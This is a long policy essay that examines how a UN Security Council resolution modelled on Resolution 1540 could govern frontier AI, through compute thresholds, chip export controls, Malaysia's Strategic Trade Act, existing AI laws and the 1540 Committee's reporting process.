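Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, under which a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings stricter duties (version consolidated to 27 July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*). It is far below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in California's frontier model statute, as enacted in 2025.

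| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | EU line (10²⁵) | California line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | above | below |
| The same with less data | 100 billion | 16 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | below | below |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | above | below |
| A larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | above | above |

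Llama 3 405B is a real model that Meta released in 2024. The figure agrees with an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR, which Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites. The second row shows how easily a developer can get under a threshold by using a fifth less data, which would hardly make the model a fifth less dangerous.

A threshold based on training compute can also miss capable models that fall well below it. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one and get much of its ability with a fraction of the computation. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, so their size overstates the compute needed to train them. A finished model can also do better on hard problems if its user lets it work for longer, which doesn't add to its training compute.

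A compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Better methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so dangerous models begin to appear below the threshold. Budgets also grow, so models that nobody finds alarming begin to exceed it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold, which reflected the technology of 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to use its legal power to update the threshold, but the July text still has the old number.

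### Capability, weights and chips

The rules could instead cover models based on their capabilities, not the compute used to train them. The EU AI Act does this as a supplement to its compute threshold. A model can fall under the Act's stricter rules because of its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and the European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. This allows the Act to cover capable models that were trained with less compute than the threshold.

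Capability is a better measure of danger, but it is harder to define in law. Anthropic's Claude Mythos can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, this skill seems to come from its general ability to understand and change complex programs. A rule against models that can attack networks would therefore also cover some of the best programming assistants, even when they are used to repair the same weaknesses. Resolution 1540's "specially designed" test would not cover any of these models.

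It is also hard to find out in time what a model can do. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and a poor result may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough or give it the right tools. A later user may then succeed at the same task. A standard defined by a harm, such as the ability to disable a power grid without human direction, need not go out of date quickly, but the tests for it will. Developers improve their models until old tests no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. The resolution should therefore name the harm and leave the tests to a document that is easier to change.

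Model weights look more like Resolution 1540's related materials, since they have to be stored and can be stolen. A rule on weights would cover theft, sale and publication, which a rule on training would not. But it would miss a customer who uses a dangerous model over the internet without ever having a copy, and an engineer who leaves with the know-how to train another. It would also need one of the other measures to determine which weights matter. In January 2025 the United States published a rule that added certain weights to its export control list, using a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations to select them. In May, before most of the rule took effect, the next administration announced that it would rescind it. Controls on a model's weights also no longer serve a purpose once somebody publishes an equally capable model.

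Chips fit Resolution 1540's system best because they are physical, a handful of companies make the most advanced ones, and customs officers can count them. A state could apply nearly every duty in the resolution's third paragraph to them with little rewording. However, the same chip can train a weather model or a dangerous one, and developers can rent computing power, as Kim notes, so they need not import any chips. Performance limits also go out of date quickly, and manufacturers design around them. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, Nvidia released versions that stayed just within the limits.

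A government can therefore use compute to decide which projects to look at early, capability to tell which of them are dangerous, and chips to find where large training runs could take place. The weights are what it should guard. Of the four, capability seems the best basis for the legal definition, with compute as a trigger for testing. A resolution that relied on compute alone would be easier to write but would start to fail within a few years.

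### If each state drew its own line

If an AI resolution obliged states to control "advanced AI models" but left the definition to them, much as Resolution 1540 does with control lists, states could adopt very different rules. A state that copied the EU's training-compute threshold would have to control the 100-billion-parameter model, while a state that copied California's would not. A third state could set its threshold at 10²⁸ operations, which would currently cover no models. All three could report to the Council that they had complied, and developers would have a reason to move to the state with the weakest rules.

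National lists differ under Resolution 1540 too, but the treaties set a minimum. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention that left sarin off its national list would still have to control sarin. AI has no equivalent minimum, so if states had the same freedom to write their own lists that made Resolution 1540 tolerable to them, an AI resolution would require little.

The Council would need to set a minimum that states could exceed but not weaken. Its Resolution 1718 of 2006, on North Korea, banned trade in items on particular lists and allowed a committee to add to them. An AI resolution could similarly state the harm in its text, place a compute trigger and a set of tests in an annex, and let a technical body propose changes. Putting the number in the resolution itself would probably make it slow to update. The European regulator has a clear power to revise its threshold but has not yet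 done so, and fifteen governments, five of them with vetoes, are unlikely to be quicker.

Pakistan's complaint about closed regimes would recur, and it would be partly justified, because only a few states have frontier developers and their experts would dominate any body that chose the tests. Seats for other countries might soften the objection but would not give expertise to those that lack it.

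### Copies, e-mails and open release

Even a good definition of the covered models would leave the problem of copying. Resolution 1540 requires states to account for sensitive items in production, use, storage and transport. An inventory check can reveal a uranium theft because material is missing, but it can't reveal that someone copied a model's weights, because the original is still there. A 100-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could also send the file over the internet without passing a customs post.

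Export control officials have met this problem before, and call it intangible technology transfer. A designer e-mails a drawing, or an engineer explains a process on a visit, and no goods cross a border. States were slow to regulate it. Of the 129 states that had reported under Resolution 1540 by 2006, Ahlström counts 80 with some export controls on weapons-related items, but only 38 that controlled intangible transfers. More states may well have such laws now, but they are hard to enforce because they depend heavily on exporters to recognise that an e-mail needs a licence and apply for one.

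Kim concludes that, for AI, officials can no longer concentrate on goods that cross borders and have to consider dealings between people of different nationalities, such as joint scientific projects, wherever they take place. The main risk is then the end user. Kim expects foreign policy to influence licensing most where the foreign ministry has more say than the export control authority. In 2004, some governments feared that measures aimed at non-State actors would eventually be used against governments themselves.

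Developers can still check end users when a model stays on their own servers, because they know, within limits, who holds each account and can close it. The check does not work against someone who steals the model, or when the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, because there is then no end user to assess. Models with published weights spread most easily but would face the fewest controls, because older export rules offer little help. Supplier arrangements generally exempt information in the public domain, and the American rule of January 2025 also excluded models with openly published weights.

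The European Union has avoided part of this problem. Arab48 reports that a developer whose model counts as a systemic risk must follow the stricter rules even if it releases the model under an open licence. This makes the developer answerable but doesn't control copies of the model. Llama 3 405B was well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk when Meta published it, and Meta cannot recall the files people have downloaded. Anyone who has those files can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

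Control is therefore reliable only before publication. An AI resolution could define "transfer" to include open release and require states to see that developers assess their most capable models first. There is a real case against going further, because open models let universities, small firms and poorer countries use and study a technology they could not afford to build, and Resolution 1540's own preamble warns against hampering peaceful cooperation. A rule confined to models that fail a test for grave harm would leave nearly all open releases unrestricted, but it would come too late for any dangerous model already in circulation. States could forbid companies to host such a model, but anyone with a copy and enough hardware could still run it.

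## How the duty passes from states to firms

Once a resolution has defined what it covers, each state has to turn it into rules that a company can follow or break. The first three operative paragraphs of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) contain the relevant duties.

### Three binding paragraphs and two requests

The first paragraph concerns the state's own conduct and forbids it to give "any form of support" to non-State actors that seek the weapons. A government can mostly comply without taking any action, provided it knows what its own officials and laboratories are doing.

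The resolution's second paragraph requires criminal law or something close to it. The laws must cover work on the weapons, attempts at that work, and anyone who is an accomplice to it, assists it or finances it, so a banker can commit the offence through financing alone.

The resolution affects ordinary companies mainly through its third paragraph, which ranges from accounting for sensitive items to export control. Border checks must catch illegal brokering as well as smuggling. Export controls cover transit, re-export and trans-shipment (moving goods from one vessel to another on the way to a third country). They also include checks on end users, controls on the financing and transport of a sale, and "criminal or civil penalties".

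The words "appropriate" and "effective" recur throughout these duties. States' measures must achieve a result, but each state decides what suits its circumstances. The resolution sets no minimum sentence or inspection schedule. This is sensible up to a point, since a country with a nuclear industry needs more law than one without, but it makes it difficult to tell a government that its law is inadequate. The Stimson Center reports that many people have questioned the wording for this reason, although model laws have brought states closer to a shared understanding. In 2011 the Council asked the 1540 Committee to consider preparing a technical reference guide, but the Committee never produced one. An AI resolution would need such a guide more, because few governments have experience regulating frontier developers.

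Two of the non-binding paragraphs cover things companies need in practice. Paragraph 6 recognises that control lists are useful and calls on states to develop them "when necessary". States must therefore control related materials, but they need not give exporters a list of which goods those are. Paragraph 8(d) calls on states to work with industry and inform it of its obligations. Germany has done this through industry conferences since 2011, and at a 2023 meeting regulators and academics discussed guidance on intangible technology transfer.

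### A factory without a law to break

Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) was a machining firm with about 30 permanent staff in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) describes how the firm came to work for the Khan network. In 2001 B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman close to Khan, offered it an order for parts he said were for the oil and gas industry. Tahir sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to advise on production. Tinner took back the drawings whenever a part was finished and told the staff he was protecting trade secrets.

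The factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminium and sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or 3.4 million dollars at the time. In October 2003 officials at the Italian port of Taranto seized five containers on their way to Libya. Wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo held thousands of parts, including 2,208 centrifuge casings.

The police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law. Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not control such parts, and the firm's managers had believed the order was legitimate. Malaysian nuclear experts who saw photographs of the parts could not say for certain what they were for.

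There is some reason to be wary of the police's view of the managers. The prime minister's son controlled SCOPE's parent company, as The Star's *Probe firm without fear or favour, PM tells police* (2004) reported. Two weeks before the police published their findings, the prime minister said he was happy that the investigation had shown no Malaysian company could build a centrifuge for weapons. The police's account of the law is more reliable, because Malaysia soon confirmed it in its first report to the 1540 Committee. Stephanie Lieggi, an export control specialist, analysed that report and found a disjointed system, which Malaysia said was based mainly on "economic reasons".

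The police chief said that Tahir had committed no crime in Malaysia and could leave, according to Fox News' *Confessed Nuclear Black Marketeer Freed*. Three months later the government detained him under the Internal Security Act, which allowed detention without trial, and held him until 2008. Malaysia had no suitable offence to charge him with, so it first did too little and then resorted to a detention that was worse than a prosecution.

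### What the Strategic Trade Act requires

The Government of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), which became the Strategic Trade Act, required a permit to export listed goods, tranship them or bring them through the country in transit. Sending technology abroad by any means also counts as an export, including reading a document aloud over the telephone. The control list follows the European Union's, according to MITI's *Regulatory Updates* (2025), a presentation by Malaysia's trade ministry. A catch-all clause covers unlisted goods if the exporter knows, has reason to believe or is told by the authorities that the goods may help a weapons programme.

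Under the bill, a company that exported a listed item without a permit faced a minimum fine of 10 million ringgit even if it did not know it needed one, or 20 million if it did. The larger fine exceeds the value of SCOPE's entire order.

The Act would probably have covered SCOPE's exports. The European list includes casings and molecular pumps designed for uranium centrifuges, and the containers at Taranto held both. But somebody at the factory would have had to recognise the parts from drawings that Tinner kept taking away. A law like this works mainly by making it risky not to ask questions, so that a careful firm wants to know why a trading company in Dubai needs thousands of identical aluminium casings. The ministry encourages this care by offering bulk permits to companies that set up an internal compliance programme with staff training, customer screening, records and audits.

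According to official figures in Azrilah Abd Aziz's *Malaysia's Regulatory Updates* (2024), the ministry approved 1,449 permits in 2011 and 2,997 in 2023, when controlled exports made up 1.93 per cent of the country's total exports by value. Thousands of companies' shipments therefore now pass through a system that did not exist in SCOPE's time. However, only 32 of the 2023 permits were for trans-shipment or transit, although smugglers had been attracted to Malaysia as a trans-shipment point. This may be because few controlled goods pass through its ports, but it seems at least as likely that many carriers don't apply for permits.

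These figures count permits, not convictions, so they show little about punishment. The presentation describes only one enforcement case, in which officials searched a boat, the Safir Kish 4, after foreign intelligence led them to invoke the catch-all clause. An earlier presentation by MITI lists investigation and prosecution among the ministry's difficulties, along with the cost of storing seized goods. Since 2022, officers have been able to settle many offences for a payment if the public prosecutor agrees.

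### How much of this was due to Resolution 1540?

Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, attributes the country's Strategic Trade Act to Resolution 1540. MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010* says that Malaysia, as a UN member, was obliged to set up export controls. *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*, by the Malaysian business association MASSA, dates the start of drafting to 2005. The Act's controls on brokering, transit and trans-shipment also closely follow paragraph 3 of the resolution.

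But parliament took six years to act on the obligation. In 2004 Malaysia told the 1540 Committee that it needed no assistance. Lieggi writes that the government long saw export controls as a threat to economic growth, and that most countries in the region regarded the resolution as an "unfunded mandate". From August 2008 the United States brought at least six criminal cases over American military technology that had passed through Malaysia, and its ambassador publicly urged the Malaysian government to move faster. Najib Razak, who became prime minister in 2009, wanted better relations with Washington, and American experts helped to draft the law. Parliament passed it on 5 April 2010, a week before President Obama's nuclear security summit. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls* remarked that passing the law had spared Malaysia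 embarrassment at the summit.

The resolution therefore seems to explain much of the Act's content, while American pressure and a new prime minister better explain its timing. If that is right, an AI resolution would also need a powerful state to press for national laws. The United States could apply that pressure because most countries want its chips, but it would first have to support the resolution.

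### A weapons law applied to AI chips

Malaysia has since applied the Strategic Trade Act to AI hardware. In early 2025, Singapore was investigating servers with restricted Nvidia chips that had been shipped to Malaysia, allegedly under false declarations about their final destination. The Star's *No violation of STA 2010 in recent Nvidia case* (2025) reported that the Malaysian ministry maintained nobody had violated the Act. The ministry later pointed out that AI servers were not on its control list.

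In July, after reports that Washington planned to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the ministry invoked the catch-all clause. Companies now need a permit to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country and must notify the authorities 30 days ahead, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025). Because the clause requires a link to weapons of mass destruction, the official purpose is to restrict chips that may contribute to such weapons, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). This rationale is strained, since Washington mainly wanted to slow China's AI development, but the Act provided no better legal basis.

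The permit rule did not keep the chips in the country. In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre to a delivery it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte has asked the customer to explain (The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, 2026). Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips (CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*), and data centres do not have to name the people who use them (The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that "we do not even know who is importing these chips" (Hindustan Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*).

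Customs officers can hardly notice that a server rack has left the country if nobody recorded its arrival. The third paragraph of Resolution 1540 deals with accounting for items before it deals with exports, whereas Malaysia has tried to control chip exports before accounting for the chips. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the government is now considering a law that would make data centre companies disclose their operators, locations and number of chips.

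### AI duties on the same pattern

An AI resolution could give each of these duties a counterpart. The first would be simple: governments would not supply money, data or computing power to developers that refused the required safeguards. The others could look like this (all of them are illustrations):

- **Prohibited development.** It would be an offence to release a model that had failed a test for grave harm, or to keep developing it without containment. Resolution 1540 can ban possession outright because no private person has a legitimate use for a nerve agent weapon. An AI developer may only discover what it has made after training, so the offence would have to start from that discovery.
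- **Licensing or registration.** A developer would notify its government before a large training run and get a licence before releasing a model above the capability line.
- **Security of model weights.** The developer would limit who can copy the weights, log every access and let outsiders test its defences.
- **Incident reporting.** It would report thefts, dangerous test results and unauthorised actions by its AI agents within a few days. Resolution 1540 has no direct equivalent, although a state that accounts for its uranium ought to learn when some is missing.
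- **Chip controls.** Sellers and data centres would record where advanced chips are, and exporters would need a permit to move them abroad.
- **Penalties.** Fines would rise with the firm's turnover, and managers who knowingly concealed a danger could go to prison.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a similar national system that would develop in stages. At first, companies would only have to notify the government of a training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval, as they already do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Belfield would enforce this by denying large quantities of advanced chips to developers that refused oversight. Resolution 1540 offers no such convenient means of enforcement, because a machining firm can buy aluminium almost anywhere. By Belfield's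 count, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

### What existing AI laws already require

Several governments have adopted parts of such a system without an order from the Security Council. The main laws are the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027), and China's 2023 measures on generative AI services and general cybersecurity rules.

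| | EU | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice or registration | Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold | None | Large developers register with the state | Filing for public services that can influence opinion |
| Before release | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Publish a report on the model and its risks | Much as in California | Security assessment for the same services |
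| Security of weights | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure | Publish and follow the firm's own policy | Much as in California | General cybersecurity law |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report serious cyber incidents within hours |
| Penalties | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines, suspension of the service |

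A state that copied the European column would meet much of the third paragraph of an AI resolution. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The American laws rely much more on publicity, since a developer largely writes its own safety policy and then has to follow it. Their fines are also small for firms of this size. Malaysia's bill sets a minimum fine of over two million dollars for a company that unknowingly exported a controlled part without a permit, which is more than California's maximum for a single violation.

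None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model, or makes it a crime to build one because of what it can do. The European and Chinese rules apply mainly to models that a company offers to others, so they may not cover a dangerous model that its developer uses only in-house. California does ask large developers to assess the risks of internal use and send the state summaries. But it requires them to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the report comes after the harm and is of limited use.

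The security duties are also vague, because "adequate" protection could mean any of the five levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for model weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. The main controls on chips are American export rules and the laws of countries that help to enforce them. No law requires a government to tell the rest of the world about a dangerous model on its territory.

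### Vague duties as a pretext

If the Security Council ordered states to adopt "appropriate effective" controls on dangerous AI without defining the danger, a government could report its censorship as compliance. China's 2023 measures, for example, require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers filter political content partly for this reason.

Resolution 1373 gives some evidence of how this can happen. It obliged states to punish terrorist acts as serious crimes but did not define terrorism. Human Rights Watch counted about 140 countries that passed or revised counter-terrorism laws between the September 2001 attacks and 2012, and many of these laws defined terrorism very broadly. Ethiopia's 2009 law covered the disruption of public services for political ends. In 2012 a court sentenced the journalist Eskinder Nega to 18 years in prison under it. The prime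 minister defended the law by saying it had been copied word for word from foreign models.

It is hard to know how much of this repression the resolution caused. Ethiopia had already prosecuted journalists and opposition leaders for treason after the disputed 2005 election, without needing a Council resolution. The resolution probably mattered more by making such laws respectable, since other governments were asking for strong legislation and had less reason to object to it.

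Resolution 1540 is less useful to a government that wants to silence critics, because it is harder to accuse a journalist of possessing sarin. Even so, Malaysia's bill went well beyond what the resolution required. It provided for warrantless searches, the interception of communications, and the death penalty in some cases where an offence resulted in death. A law on dangerous AI would affect speech more directly than either, since a model produces text and millions of people use it to find information. Officials who can inspect a developer's servers for security reasons may also be able to read its customers' conversations.

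The usual safeguard is a clause requiring states to respect human rights. The Council included one in a declaration on terrorism in January 2003, but Ethiopia still passed its law six years later, so it would be unwise to rely on such a clause alone. A narrow definition of the harm should give more protection, particularly if it expressly excludes political opinions and lawful criticism. The resolution could also give developers and users a right to challenge orders in court, and bar inspectors from customers' data without a judge's approval. A government could still censor models, but it could not plausibly claim that the Council had required it to.

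### Would licensing protect the largest firms?

Some costs of getting a licence are the same however small the applicant is. A company worth a trillion dollars can employ a department to write safety reports, while a new competitor might have to take engineers off its product to write them. The largest developers also know the most about the technology, so regulators will tend to ask them what the rules should be.

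Belfield thinks this worry is manageable, because a compute threshold limits the rules to a few companies that can afford frontier training. Compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they spend on the model. This answer works as long as dangerous models remain that expensive to make. If the rules depend on capability, as they probably should, they will apply to smaller developers once training methods get cheaper. California applies most of its duties only to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, which protects small firms but would also exempt one with a very dangerous model.

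The American chip rule of November 2026 shows how an exemption can favour established companies even if nobody designed it to. Data centre operators in Malaysia and several other countries have 90 days to get an American licence. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). The exemption has a security rationale, since Washington can already supervise the parent companies. But regional executives complained that officials had set the deadline without explaining how to apply. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop server shipments to Malaysia, and independent operators had to wait while American-owned ones could carry on. Shares in YTL Power, a local data centre company, fell 10.4 per cent.

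An AI resolution could reduce this effect by requiring states to publish their licensing criteria before licences become mandatory, and to apply the same criteria to foreign and domestic firms. A regulator that missed a decision deadline would have to give reasons that the applicant could challenge in court. Governments could also pay for small developers' safety tests. That seems better than exempting those developers, because the public would bear some of the cost of a rule meant to protect it, and a dangerous model would still be tested whoever built it.

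## Reports, the Committee and its experts

Resolution 1540 requires states to pass certain laws but only asks them to report on what they have done. In the fourth operative paragraph, the Council "decides" to set up the 1540 Committee and then, in the same sentence, "calls upon" states to send it a first report within six months on the steps they have taken or intend to take. A government that has passed every required law therefore meets its binding duties even if it never reports. Reporting on laws it still intends to pass does not fulfil those duties, however detailed the report.

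By August 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had sent a first report, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). In 2022, eighteen years after it set the original deadline, the Council was still only calling upon states that had not reported to do so "without delay".

### From the report to the matrix

The report goes to the Group of Experts, a small staff of specialists who work for the Committee. They sort the report's contents into a matrix, a table for each state with fields that correspond to the resolution's requirements. The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* sets out the procedure. The experts supplement the report with other official information, including what the government has told other international organisations. The Committee then shares the draft with the state, which can comment and add material. Once the two agree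 on the contents, the Committee approves the matrix and publishes it if the state consents. Every few years the Committee tallies the results from the matrices in a comprehensive review of all states.

Many fields contain one of four marks.

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | The Committee considers that the state has taken a required step, or has cited a law or official practice as evidence of one |
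| ? | The measures cited may be incomplete or beside the point |
| NA | The field does not apply, because the state has declared in a legally binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities |
| Blank | There is too little information for an X or a question mark |

The Committee warns that an X means only that the experts found a relevant measure, not necessarily that the state has met its obligation in that field. Malaysia's transit controls, for example, should receive an X however few permits the trade ministry issues under them. The template also covers enforcement, but the usual entry is the penalty set by statute, which does not show that anyone has been penalised.

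Blanks in the matrix are harder to interpret, because a reader can't tell whether the state has no law on the subject or has a good one that nobody has reported.

The Committee insists that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance. That frustrates anyone who wants to know which states are failing, but it probably helps to explain why governments cooperate, since few would help to fill in a table that others could use as evidence against them. The drawback is that each state has a say over its own entry and over whether outsiders see it.

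Matrices also go out of date because updates are voluntary. Between March 2024 and August 2025, two states sent the Committee additional information. Liberia, which sits on the Council, and therefore the Committee, in 2026, last submitted a national report in 2013, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026).

Some of this reflects a shortage of officials rather than a lack of goodwill. The Stimson Center describes a 2020 survey that reached the national contact points of 105 states. Only 34 replied, and many of them found reporting difficult or were unclear about their role. The Center also thinks reporting is useful in itself, because it makes ministries of trade, health and foreign affairs talk to each other. That would be useful for AI, where a defence ministry may know of a project that the country's AI regulator has never heard of.

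### How the mandate grew

The Council created the Committee for two years but has kept it running for more than twenty. Later resolutions gave it additional tasks.

| Resolution | Mandate runs to | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1673 (2006) | April 2008 | A work programme to promote implementation, including the collection of information on what states had done |
| 1810 (2008) | April 2011 | Voluntary national action plans; a request to consider a comprehensive review; attention to proliferation financing |
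| 1977 (2011) | April 2021 | A formal Group of Experts, with eight posts at first; regular comprehensive reviews; collection of effective practices |
| 2325 (2016) | No change | More outreach to parliaments and industry; training for national contact points |
| 2663 (2022) | November 2032 | A review by December 2027 and another before the mandate ends; technical guides; a multi-year outreach programme |

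Two short extensions covered the period from April 2021 to November 2022, while the Committee finished a review. None of these resolutions made the requested reports mandatory or gave the Committee a right to inspect anything.

The Committee completed its first technical guide, on national export controls, about fourteen years after the Council suggested one. States may use or ignore it.

### Fifteen members with a veto each

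The Council needs only nine votes to pass a resolution that binds 193 states, but the 1540 Committee decides by consensus, even on whether an expert can travel to a workshop. It often uses a "no-objection procedure", in which a proposal passes unless a member objects in time. Elected members can therefore block a proposal as easily as permanent members can.

The Council chooses the chairs of its committees in much the same way. It names them in a presidential note, which a single member can block, according to the website The Procedure of the UN Security Council. Members negotiate the chairs of all the committees as one package, according to the *May 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. A dispute over one committee can therefore leave the others without a chair.

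In 2025 several newly elected members wanted the same posts, and the Council did not agree on its committee chairs until 29 May, the date of its *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2025). Until then the Council's president chaired every committee, but the presidency passes to another country each month. The 1540 Committee discussed topics for a January meeting when it met on 2 December 2024, but its own list shows no further formal meeting until 17 June 2025.

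The delay also pushed the chair's annual briefing from the first quarter to 6 August. The chair, Panama's ambassador Eloy Alfaro de Alba, reported then that the Committee was still working towards a programme for the year. It never agreed on one, and Laura Navalta, a British diplomat who works on the resolution, told UNODA that six revisions of the draft had failed.

The Committee continued its outreach in 2025, which it could do without settling what it is for. It took part in 26 events, down from 32 in 2024, and in December it trained national contact points from Latin America and the Caribbean for the first time since 2016.

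Panama's term as chair ended with the year, and the Council had again failed to agree on a successor. The permanent members received a list of proposed chairs by October 2025 but replied only in late December. Two reported disputes were unrelated to Resolution 1540. The United States apparently opposed Colombia's bid to chair the committee on Haiti sanctions, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that by August the main dispute concerned the committee on Iran sanctions.

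The United States, as the Council's president for March 2026, therefore gave the 1540 briefing on 16 March. Every member spoke of the resolution's importance, and many asked for the empty chair and expert posts to be filled. Five months later there were still no chairs. In a statement, the elected members and those due to join them in 2027 called this "the longest delay in the Council's history" (Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint press stakeout on subsidiary bodies by the elected members*).

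Britain got the Committee to adopt a work programme for 2026 after a single draft. It has been vice-chair since 2011 and held the Council's presidency in February, so its diplomats knew what each member would accept. Navalta says they also avoided subjects likely to cause disagreement. The programme got the Committee working again, though its quick adoption suggests that members agree fastest when a programme leaves out the hard questions.

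### Experts who wait for an invitation

In March 2026 the Group of Experts had six people to cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in 193 states. The Group has nine posts, and Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) says that the Committee was still considering candidates for the three vacancies.

The Stimson Center writes that the experts also have no agreed mandate to engage with a state unprompted, unlike those who serve other Council committees. An expert who suspected that another factory was making centrifuge parts for a smuggler could not write to the government concerned without being asked. The experts also may not tell a state directly how best to carry out the resolution. The resolution's duties officially carry equal weight, so the Committee has developed no systematic way to assess which gaps are most dangerous. A small island with a busy port might do well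 to start with trans-shipment, but the experts can't suggest this to its government unprompted.

The experts may be unable to attend events even when they are invited. Britain complained in August 2025 that "unwarranted objections" from some members had kept them away from outreach events (*The United Kingdom reiterates its call for all states to fully implement*, 2025). In November the United States blamed a single Council member for the experts' absence from regional meetings. The United States wants the Committee to supervise the experts less, while Russia wants them to act under the Committee's strict direction and said at the November meeting that others were trying to extend the experts' activities beyond the mandate.

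Russia's position has some merit. Fifteen governments agreed on the text of the mandate, and if the experts can extend it through habit, states have less reason to agree to the next one. Many countries accepted the resolution in 2004 on the understanding that they would decide what their own laws said. An expert with views about what is "appropriate" could gradually become an inspector whom nobody voted for. India raised a similar worry in the original debate when it asked "who will monitor the monitors?"

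These are good reasons to stop experts from grading states without permission, but much weaker reasons to keep them out of a regional workshop whose organisers want them there. The Committee's consensus rule applies equally to both.

UN officials have partly got round this. UNODA has its own regional coordinators for the resolution, and the Stimson Center thinks they prevent a single Council member from blocking everything. In the first months of 2026 they spoke at meetings in Tokyo, Manila, Monrovia and Uganda. They can explain the resolution and help a government draft a report, but they do not decide what goes into the government's matrix.

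### Preparing the 2027 review

The next comprehensive review is due by December 2027. In December 2025 the Committee adopted a paper on how to conduct it, and the experts have started to update the matrices. States had until the end of May 2026 to send new information. On 29 June the experts briefed UNODA's director, Adedeji Ebo, on the preparations. Staff cuts at the UN will slow translation, and the British programme allows for this. Britain plans to redo its whole matrix.

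That is a better start than the year before suggested, but the last review shows how long the process can take. The chair was already briefing regional groups on it in February 2020. The pandemic delayed the open consultations until the middle of 2022, and members were still discussing the contents of the final report that July. The Council adopted Resolution 2663 on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the review began, OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-3, the model from which ChatGPT's first version descended.

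### What the cycle would need for AI

Frontier developers now release new leading models several times a year. If an AI resolution copied the 1540 timetable, information a state submitted at the end of May 2026 would be nineteen months old when the review appeared. A developer could train and release a dangerous model, and others could copy it, before the Committee finished reviewing states' laws.

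A statute that requires tests before release applies to next year's models as well as this year's, so a yearly check that it still exists is probably enough. Information about practice, such as which companies are training large models and whether the regulator has looked at any of them, goes out of date faster. An AI resolution could ask for a legal report once a year and a shorter report on practice every three months. News of a stolen model should go to other governments within days, without waiting for the Committee to approve it.

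The reports would also have to be compulsory. The paragraph could begin "Decides that all States shall report" and set deadlines. States might still miss them, but failure to report would then itself be a breach, and the Committee would not have to prove anything about the state's laws first.

The contents would have to change too. Officials at an export control forum in Manila in March 2026 repeatedly said that a control system can't be judged by its licensing procedures and lists alone, and that its practice counts as much. The rows below illustrate how an AI matrix could record both.

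| Duty | Entry on the law | Entry on practice |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Does a law require them? | How many of the covered models released this quarter did the regulator examine first? Did it delay any? |
| Security of model weights | Must developers protect them? | When did outsiders last try to steal them in a test, and has the developer fixed what they found? |
| Incident reports | Is there a deadline? | How many reports arrived, and how long after the event? |
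| Advanced chips | Does export require a permit? | What share of the chips on record have inspectors actually located? |
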